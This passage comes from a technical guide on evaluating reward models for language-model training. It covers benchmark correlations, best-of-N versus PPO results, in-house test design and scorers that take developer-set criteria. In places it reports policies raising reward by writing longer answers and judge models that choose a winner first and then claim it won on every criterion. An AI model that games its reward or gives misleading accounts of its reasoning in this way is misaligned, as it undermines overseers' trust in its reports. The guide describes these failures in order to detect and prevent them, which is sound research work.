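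The test conditions probably raised the correlation. The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which tends to have that effect. Malik and colleagues also used a fairly weak model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, to write the responses, because stronger models got so many of the 16 responses right that the choice among them mattered less. The benchmark may therefore be less predictive for a developer with a strong policy model.

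The table gives fuller results from Malik and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment with 17 reward models. They trained the same Tulu model with the PPO (proximal policy optimisation) algorithm, using prompts from Tulu's preference data and a β of 0.05. The model averaged 54.1 before this training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Policy average after PPO |
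|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, matching prompts, competent | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, matching prompts, poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu base, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

RewardBench 2 identified the poor reward models but could not rank the competent ones. Among the nine reward models in the first row, the one with the second-lowest score trained the best policy. The highest-scoring of all 17 reward models, at 72.9, raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points.

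That reward model and the policy are closely related. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B both started from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training, so a developer can't assume that two models match because both derive from Llama 3.1. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for drift (β = 0.0325), and the gap remained. Other benchmarks also failed to reveal the gap. RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE Correctness (a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers) all gave the Llama-based reward models high scores.

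But only three of the 17 reward models had a mismatched base, and all three shared the same base. Malik and colleagues also tested only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy. The results show that a mismatch can remove most of the benefit of training, but they don't show how often this happens.

A more controlled experiment supports the difference between best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on data with different shares of the labels reversed. They treated each in turn as the true standard of quality and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each, they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it trained on the copy:

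share achieved = (quality after training on the copy − starting quality) / (quality after training on the true standard − starting quality)

If quality starts at 2, and training on the true standard raises it to 4 while training on the copy raises it to 3, the copy's share of the gain is 0.5. Across the combinations, a copy's accuracy correlated with the outcome at 0.75 in best-of-N and 0.64 in PPO. Policies trained on equally accurate copies could still turn out quite differently. These runs used no penalty for drift, which probably made PPO less predictable than in normal use.

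How well a scorer's accuracy predicted results also depended on the type of prompt. In best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with results in mathematics, while accuracy on any other category correlated at 0.24 to 0.34. A scorer's accuracy on chat is therefore a weak guide to how well it will choose between solutions to mathematics problems. In PPO, even accuracy on mathematics prompts barely predicted results in mathematics (a correlation of 0.15), perhaps because training on one type of prompt affects the others.

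Generative reward models have the same problem. *R-Align* (2026) describes two, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, with similar accuracy on three benchmarks. Each supplied the rewards for training a Qwen3-8B policy under the same settings. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. The other policy's average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, which may have helped.

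In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not reliably lead to better Arena-Hard results. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy gained reward largely by writing longer answers, while with a 72-billion-parameter model, answer length stayed much more stable and results were better. Benchmark accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some reward errors can help training.

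### Benchmarks that disagree with each other

Benchmarks don't all measure one general quality, so a developer can't simply trust whichever is most convenient. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and newer benchmarks, and found only weak correlations. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to more than 90, results on the newer benchmarks improved, worsened or stayed about the same.

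The full results include 24 Bradley–Terry reward models that predate the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Across these models, the correlation between scores on RewardBench and PPE Preference, which uses votes by real users, works out to −0.03, or 0.17 without the most extreme model. Two of the models nearly swap ranks between the two benchmarks.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | RMB |
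|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4 | 76.7 | 52.3 | 53.4 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 80.8 | 45.5 | 62.8 | 72.0 |

Starling-RM-34B has the lowest RewardBench score of the 24 scorers but the highest score on RMB, a benchmark of everyday tasks. QRM-Gemma-2-27B ranks third on RewardBench and last on RMB, and its score of 52.3 on real users' votes is barely better than guessing. One likely reason for Starling's high RMB score is that GPT-4's ratings determined the preferred responses in RMB, and Starling was trained on GPT-4's preferences.

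Small changes in training can also raise a model's score on one benchmark and lower it on another. Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from its first dataset because they overlapped with RewardBench's prompts, then released new versions of its models. The eight-billion-parameter model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 on RewardBench but fell from 71.8 to 64.7 on RM-Bench. The overlap therefore doesn't seem to have inflated the original RewardBench score. Skywork may also have changed other settings.

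Across the 17 reward models in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, five sets of benchmark scores had correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 with one another. These high correlations don't necessarily conflict with the Skywork comparison, whose 31 models were all among the best available. The 17 include deliberately bad models, which any reasonable test would rank last. Benchmarks can consistently rank bad models last and still rank the good ones differently, and a developer usually has to choose between good ones.

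### A test on the developer's own traffic

A developer can test all four premises at once by measuring whether a scorer prefers the right response on real prompts. Suppose a company requires its support assistant to answer without promising a refund. The test could work like this:

1. Sample prompts from the product's own traffic, using a different prompt for each pair.
2. Have the policy model write a response to each, and edit a copy so that it breaks the rule but is otherwise as similar as possible.
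3. Adjust the wording so that the response that follows the rule is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half.
4. Score both responses and count how often the one that follows the rule scores higher.

Adding a promise usually makes the bad response longer, so unless response lengths are balanced, a scorer that favours short answers could appear to apply the rule.

The number of pairs determines how precise the result is. For an accuracy of p measured on n pairs, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

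margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a scorer gets 70% of 200 pairs right, its true accuracy is probably within about 6 points of that, between 64% and 76%. With 50 pairs the margin is about 13 points, and with 800 it is about 3.

A developer comparing two scorers on the same pairs should look at the pairs on which they disagree. Suppose the first scorer gets 70% of 200 pairs right, the second gets 76%, and they disagree on 40. The second scorer must have been right on 26 of those 40 and the first on 14. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time.

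Pairs that differ in only one criterion show whether a scorer rewards it, but not how much weight it gets. The invented scorer from earlier would get 100% on such pairs, because meeting the constraint always adds 0.5. But it would still score a response that broke the constraint higher whenever that response had one more point of substance. A developer with a mandatory rule therefore also needs pairs in which the response that breaks the rule is better in other ways. In the support example, that response could explain the returns process more clearly but promise a refund.

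Wen, Lou and colleagues found that accuracy was a better predictor when the test compared more responses per prompt, even with the same annotation budget. The most informative pairs for best-of-N compared an average response with a poor one, while those for PPO compared a good response with an average one, because PPO training moves the policy towards responses that already score well. Taking every response from the policy model did not consistently improve the prediction, so a developer can reuse responses from other models if the prompts are realistic.

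Specialised benchmarks follow a similar approach. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which judges responses by tailored criteria, reports a significantly higher correlation with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks. *PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on counselling conversations, for which HelpSteer3 provides little direct training data because it bans medical advice. To check whether PRMB's rankings matter in practice, its developers had reward models choose from 16 replies to new counselling prompts, then scored the chosen replies with BERTScore. This metric measures similarity to a reference text and can miss whether a reply is appropriate for the client. A company running the same check would do better to have qualified people judge a sample.

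A short trial is also worthwhile before a long reinforcement learning run. The developer should track answer length and have people or a separate judge rate the answers, because the reward alone would not have revealed the collapse in *R-Align*.

### When a strong general scorer is enough

Many developers could reasonably object that this testing is unnecessary because the best general scorers are good at most things. Malik and colleagues' results partly support this objection. In best-of-16, reward models with higher general scores usually chose better answers. In PPO, the RewardBench 2 scores of nine competent reward models spanned almost 19 points, but the policies trained with them finished within 1.2 points of one another, so looking for a slightly better scorer would have gained little.

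A general scorer is therefore a sensible choice for best-of-N or filtering responses to the same prompt when the prompts resemble its training data and the developer mainly wants accurate, relevant answers. If a program can check the mandatory rules, the developer can also use it to remove responses that break them before scoring the rest. In the invented example, the program could discard B for breaking the constraint, and the scorer would then correctly choose A over C.

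The case is much weaker when a rule needs judgement, when a system prompt has to override the user, or when the product covers subjects missing from the training data. The low scores on Precise IF and IF-RewardBench show that a scorer with a high average can still handle explicit constraints poorly. A small error rate may be acceptable in a writing assistant but not in one that tells customers what they are owed.

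For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a leading reward model's training recipe rather than download its weights. That means training a new reward model from the policy's own base model, on prompts like those the policy will see. This is practical when the recipe uses tens or hundreds of thousands of public preference pairs, but harder for Skywork-Reward-V2, whose recipe involved 26 million pairs and months of human checking.

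## Scorers that can be given a developer's own criteria

A developer who copies a leading reward model's training recipe also copies what it rewards. Developers can instead apply their own criteria in several ways, each with different requirements.

| Method | What the developer supplies | How to change the target later |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight separate ratings | A number for each rating | Change the numbers |
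| State the criterion as text | A written principle or test | Rewrite the text |
| Let the model write its own criteria | Nothing | No direct control |
| Weight the training data | Labelled example pairs | Relearn the weights and retrain |

### Reweighting separate ratings

The reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 in 2024 have five outputs instead of one. Each output predicts a rating from 0 to 4 for one attribute: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity. To turn the ratings into a single score, the researchers used a weighted sum:

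score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

They chose these weights because they best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench's prompts. Complexity and verbosity don't count at all, but a company that wants short answers could give verbosity a negative weight. In this invented example, that reverses the ranking:

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Verbosity | NVIDIA's weights | With −0.5 for verbosity |
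|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7.60 | 6.10 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 6.95 | 6.45 |

Response A scores 0.65 higher than response B before verbosity is counted, and it is two points more verbose, so any verbosity weight below −0.325 ranks B first. The developer can change this weight without new labels or retraining.

Shifting weight between attributes that rise and fall together, as helpfulness and correctness do in HelpSteer2, has little effect on how responses are ranked. If the ratings followed a normal distribution with the correlations reported earlier, ranking responses by helpfulness alone or by correctness alone would put about 89% of pairs in the same order. For helpfulness and verbosity, the figure would be about 52%, barely above chance, so a developer can change the ranking a good deal by reweighting verbosity.

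HelpSteer2's annotators agreed least about the more independent attributes. After filtering, their weighted kappa was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, but 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for coherence and complexity. Adding a sixth attribute would take about 73,000 more ratings, because the dataset has 21,362 responses with an average of 3.41 annotators each.

ArmoRM, another multi-attribute model from 2024, adds its rating layer to an existing reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, list ArmoRM's RewardBench 2 scores as 66.5 overall and 41.9 on Precise IF, so rating attributes separately did not make it good at detecting broken constraints.

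To avoid the labelling cost, Zhang and colleagues reweight features that a network finds by itself. Their sparse autoencoder represents a language model's internal state with a few active features out of tens of thousands. They use ordinary preference pairs to learn a weight for each feature, and GPT-4o describes the features after examining text that activates them. One feature responds to harmful advice and has a negative weight. When they multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature, the scores of correct responses to unsafe requests rose and other scores hardly changed.

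That experiment changed scores in a controlled way but did not show that the model then ranked responses better. Developers are also limited to reweighting the features that the autoencoder learned, which may not include one for a company's refund policy.

### Stating the criterion in words

A principle-following reward model takes a written criterion along with the prompt and responses, so the developer can change what the model rewards by editing a sentence. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an open eight-billion-parameter model of this kind. They wrote 200 principles about content, logic, structure, style and tone, such as favouring clear language without jargon, and used 150 of them for training.

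Making the training data took three steps:

1. Several language models respond to the same prompt while trying to follow a principle.
2. Four LLM judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) grade the responses from 1 to 5 on how well they follow it, and rank them.
3. An algorithm finds the longest ranking in which enough of the judges, for example three of the four, support the order of every pair.

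This produced about 4,000 ranked lists, equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on the lists with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier. The model writes out its reasoning, scores every response and ranks them all. A well-formed answer accounts for 15% of its reward and accuracy for 85%. Large mistakes reduce the reward more than small ones. For example, if the correct scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two responses lowers the reward more than swapping the last two.

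The researchers' benchmark, RABench, uses the other 50 principles with prompts from RewardBench. Ten language models wrote the responses, and the same four judges ranked them. Two people checked each ranking, and the researchers kept the 1,002 that both accepted, which contain 31,806 pairs.

| Scorer | Pairs in the right order on RABench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9% |
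| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM (ordinary reward model) | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B (RewardAnything's base model) | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (ordinary reward model) | 63.0% |

Training raised the base model's accuracy by more than ten points on principles it had never seen. But four judges, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, helped set the correct rankings, and RewardAnything was trained on rankings by the same four. All three models may therefore score higher here than they would against rankings made by people.

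A more serious concern is that a model might ignore the principle and reward general quality. The version without principles still ordered 67.4% of pairs correctly, achieving more than half of the full model's improvement over guessing. Stronger language models probably write better responses and also follow principles more closely, so a scorer can do fairly well on RABench by recognising good writing.

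The principle does make a difference, though. Yu and colleagues varied only the principle on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is longer or better formatted. RewardAnything was right 82.5% of the time when the principle was to consider correctness alone, and 81.6% when it was to consider length only if correctness was equal. It did notably worse when the principle gave length and correctness equal weight. A developer can check for the same effect by running the in-house test described earlier with a principle and then with its opposite. If the scorer picks the same responses both times, the principle isn't affecting its choices.

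The wording of the principle also affects how well the scorer works. A principle that only listed two goals, accuracy and detail, sometimes worked worse than the vague "Good responses are preferred." The best results came from a principle that ranked the goals and explained what to do when they conflicted. So the developer has to decide on the trade-offs before writing the principle, including cases like the medical summary that was accurate but too long.

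Yu and colleagues also report that RewardAnything scores 86.4% overall on RM-Bench, the highest score in their comparison. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, point out that this figure averages over individual samples instead of the benchmark's four subject areas. Averaged over the four areas, RewardAnything scores 83.1%, slightly below the 83.9% of RM-R1, a generative reward model four times its size.

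### Principles from human feedback

RewardAnything's principles came from its developers and its labels from language models. *RLBFF* instead takes both from people, using the written explanations that accompany HelpSteer3's ratings. A language model extracts principles from each explanation, along with a yes or no for whether the response satisfies each one. For example, a complaint that a program lacks explanatory comments becomes "includes inline comments: no". A reward model trained on these labels learns to judge whether a response satisfies a given principle.

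The first pass produced 1.2 million principles. NVIDIA kept a principle only if all the other annotators had mentioned something similar about the same response, which left about 100,000. In a check of 126 examples, the majority of three volunteers agreed with the extracted principle and its answer 88.9% of the time.

Models trained this way reached 86.2% on RM-Bench and could outperform Bradley–Terry models trained on matched data. NVIDIA also built PrincipleBench, which has 487 pairs of responses where all three annotators agreed that one response satisfies a principle and the other doesn't. PrincipleBench tests principle-following more directly than RABench does, but its principles are broad, such as avoiding repetition or irrelevant information.

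The training principles are similarly broad. After filtering, only 1,414 distinct principles remained. More than half were single words, and the most common concerned clarity, accuracy and relevance. A developer's rule against promising refunds is much more specific, so good results on clarity may not carry over to it.

### Scoring a response against one test

Contextual AI's LMUnit scores a response against a single stated requirement, which its developers call a unit test, after the small checks programmers write for their code. Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024, *LMUnit*) trained versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters from Llama 3.1. The tests resemble the checklist items discussed earlier, but LMUnit is trained specifically to score responses against them.

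The training data combines existing ratings, including HelpSteer2's, with synthetic examples. A language model writes tests for a prompt and then writes responses that satisfy each test to different degrees. LMUnit predicts a probability for each possible score, and the final score is their weighted average:

score = sum of (each possible score × its probability)

If the model gives a score of 4 a probability of 0.7 and a score of 5 a probability of 0.3, the result is 4.3. Training adds three losses together. The first trains the model to write explanations and scores, the second penalises the squared distance from the correct score, and the third is the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs, with an extra rule that pulls tied responses towards equal scores.

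The table shows accuracy on three tests. In Contextual AI's own set and InFoBench, the scorer judges whether a response meets a particular requirement, and in RewardBench it compares pairs of responses.

| Scorer | Contextual AI's own tests | InFoBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.8 | 92.8 | 84.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.5 | 91.6 | 84.2 |
| LMUnit, 8B | 94.1 | 91.3 | 83.2 |
| LMUnit, 70B | 93.6 | 89.0 | 91.6 |

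LMUnit's large lead is on its developer's internal set. On InFoBench, which other researchers built, both versions trail the two general models, and the larger version trails the smaller one. The main argument for using LMUnit to check explicit requirements is therefore cost, since an open model with eight billion parameters came within 1.5 points of GPT-4o.

A developer with several tests also has to combine the results. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues replaced one overall judgement with a set of equally weighted general tests, the 70B model's RewardBench score fell from 91.6 to 90.5. Fitting the weights to half of the benchmark's human preferences raised it to 93.5. A developer who wants a good overall score therefore needs some preference data as well as a list of tests.

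### What reading the criterion costs

RewardAnything writes out its reasoning for every judgement, which makes it much slower than an ordinary reward model that scores in a single pass. Without the reasoning, its accuracy on RABench falls from 81.9% to 73.9%, close to that of the untrained base model.

Yu and colleagues reduce computation by judging all the responses to a prompt in one call. A scorer that compares two responses at a time needs up to 45 calls to rank ten, and reinforcement learning repeats those calls for every prompt. LMUnit can skip its explanations and produce only a score, but it needs a separate judgement for each test. Scoring ten responses on six tests takes 60 short judgements, compared with ten for an ordinary reward model.

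A developer can avoid much of this by using the slow scorer only once, to label a few thousand pairs according to the stated principle, and then training a conventional reward model on those pairs to do the remaining scoring. The fast model's criteria are then fixed again, and it repeats any mistakes in the labels.

### Criteria that the model writes itself

Some generative reward models write their own criteria before choosing between two responses, rather than following a principle the developer supplies. *RLBFF* notes that users of two such models, DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, cannot specify their own principles. The criteria can still help a developer understand a verdict, if the model based it on them.

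Two papers from 2026 found that ordinary training makes this less likely. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a model called STEP-GRM to write criteria, decide which response is better on each one (or call a tie) and then pick an overall winner. When reinforcement learning rewarded only picking the correct winner, the model picked winners more accurately but became worse at judging its own criteria. It could choose a response first, perhaps for its length, and then claim that this response won on every criterion.

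To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model to judge one criterion at a time. This checker sees the two responses and a single criterion, but not the other criteria or the overall verdict. The criterion reward is:

criterion reward = verdicts that match the checker's / all verdicts

Suppose STEP-GRM correctly picks response A and marks A as the winner on all four criteria it wrote, while the checker scores two as wins for A, one as a win for B and one as a tie. The reward for picking the winner is 1, but the criterion reward is 0.5. During training, a copy of the model that is given a good set of criteria also guides which criteria STEP-GRM writes.

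*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds an earlier step, in which the model lists the differences between the two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. It then derives its criteria from the material ones. In its training demonstrations, the language model that wrote the criteria was given the prompt and the list of differences but not the responses, so it couldn't tailor the criteria to a favourite. Reinforcement learning then multiplies two scores, one for picking the correct winner and one for finding the same evidence as a reference assessment, so a correct choice made for the wrong reasons earns little or nothing.

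Both papers tested their models on human judgements from HelpSteer3. The last column gives the share of verdicts that were correct but lacked the right evidence, so lower is better. The test procedures differed, so the two models' results aren't directly comparable.

| Training | STEP-GRM: correct winner | STEP-GRM: correct on criteria | RightDiff: correct winner | RightDiff: right for the wrong reasons |
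|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 72.8% | 58.6% | 74.5% | 10.8% |
| Plus rewards for the winner only | 74.9% | 54.3% | 75.1% | 22.5% |
| Plus rewards for the assessment | 76.7% | 65.8% | 77.7% | 4.6% |

Rewarding the assessment improved both the reasons and the final choices. However, the papers share several researchers and the same pool of about 109,000 training pairs, so neither independently confirms the other. Both also used Qwen models to write the training assessments and to turn HelpSteer3's human judgements into reference assessments. Some of the improvement may come from learning to assess responses as a Qwen model would.

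The better reasons made only a small difference to the policies trained with these scorers. Both papers used their scorers to choose preference pairs for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, the policy scored 42.1 with STEP-GRM, 42.5 with RightDiff, and 41.5 with the Skywork reward model, which writes no reasons.

RightDiff's criteria for a material difference could also conflict with a developer's. In its training data, length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. A company's style rule would therefore have to appear in the prompt, and the developer still would not control how the model turned it into criteria. Comparisons can also be long. During training, RightDiff could write up to 4,096 tokens for each one, and at that limit, comparing every pair among ten responses would take more than 180,000 tokens.

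### Weighting the training data

A developer can also keep an ordinary reward model and change how much each training pair influences it. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn these influences from a small target set, meaning pairs labelled the way the developer wants. Each pair in the large training set gets a weight w, and training reduces the weighted loss:

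weighted loss = w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + … + wₙ × lossₙ

All the weights start at 1. The method trains the reward model, measures its loss on the target set, and calculates how a slight increase in each weight would have changed that loss. It lowers the weights of pairs that made the target loss worse, raises those of pairs that improved it, and repeats. In its basic form, the update is:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the target loss

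If the result is negative, the weight becomes zero. With a step size of 0.5 and a slope of 0.2, a pair's weight drops from 1 to 0.9. To save computation, the method can split a training run into as many as 20 segments and update the weights after each. Updating after every training step worked much worse.

Driss and colleagues tested this on 155,577 votes from LMArena, with a target set of 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and programming, and measured the results on another 6,796 pairs. Weighting reduced the loss of a small reward model from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that guesses has a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned almost nothing useful for this target. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the typical probability given to the correct choice rose from about 0.52 to 0.57. The weighted model is clearly better but still a weak scorer, partly because its base model has only half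 a billion parameters.

In a separate comparison, weighting also did better than discarding data, with a loss of 0.578 against 0.619 for the best method of selecting a subset. Strict selection tended to keep pairs in which the longer response had won, which could train the reward model to favour longer responses.

The developer could instead add the target pairs to the ordinary training data. The researchers compared these uses at several amounts of target data, each time with 33,000 human votes as the base data. Reserving 250 target pairs to set the weights and training on the rest gave the lowest loss every time. A developer with a few thousand labelled examples therefore doesn't have to hold many of them back from training.

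Weighting can also make cheap labels more useful. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with LMArena's voters on only 68% of pairs, and adding 110,000 of its labels to 45,000 human votes made a reward model worse when the data was unweighted. With learned weights, the combined data produced a better reward model than the human votes alone.

Learning the weights takes several training runs, but it can be done on a small model. Weights learned with a half-billion-parameter model also improved reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers also trained a simple formula to predict a pair's weight from its text, and it worked on pairs that weren't used to learn the weights. The weighting doesn't slow down the finished reward model, because all the extra work happens before anyone uses it.

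The method can only change how much existing pairs count. If no LMArena voter compared a response that promises a refund with one that doesn't, reweighting can't add that comparison. Weights can't go below zero, so the method can ignore a label that contradicts the developer's criteria but can't reverse it the way Movva and colleagues did for refusals. Driss and colleagues also targeted broad subject areas with plenty of related votes. For a rule specific to one product, the developer would probably have to write new pairs and add them to the training data.
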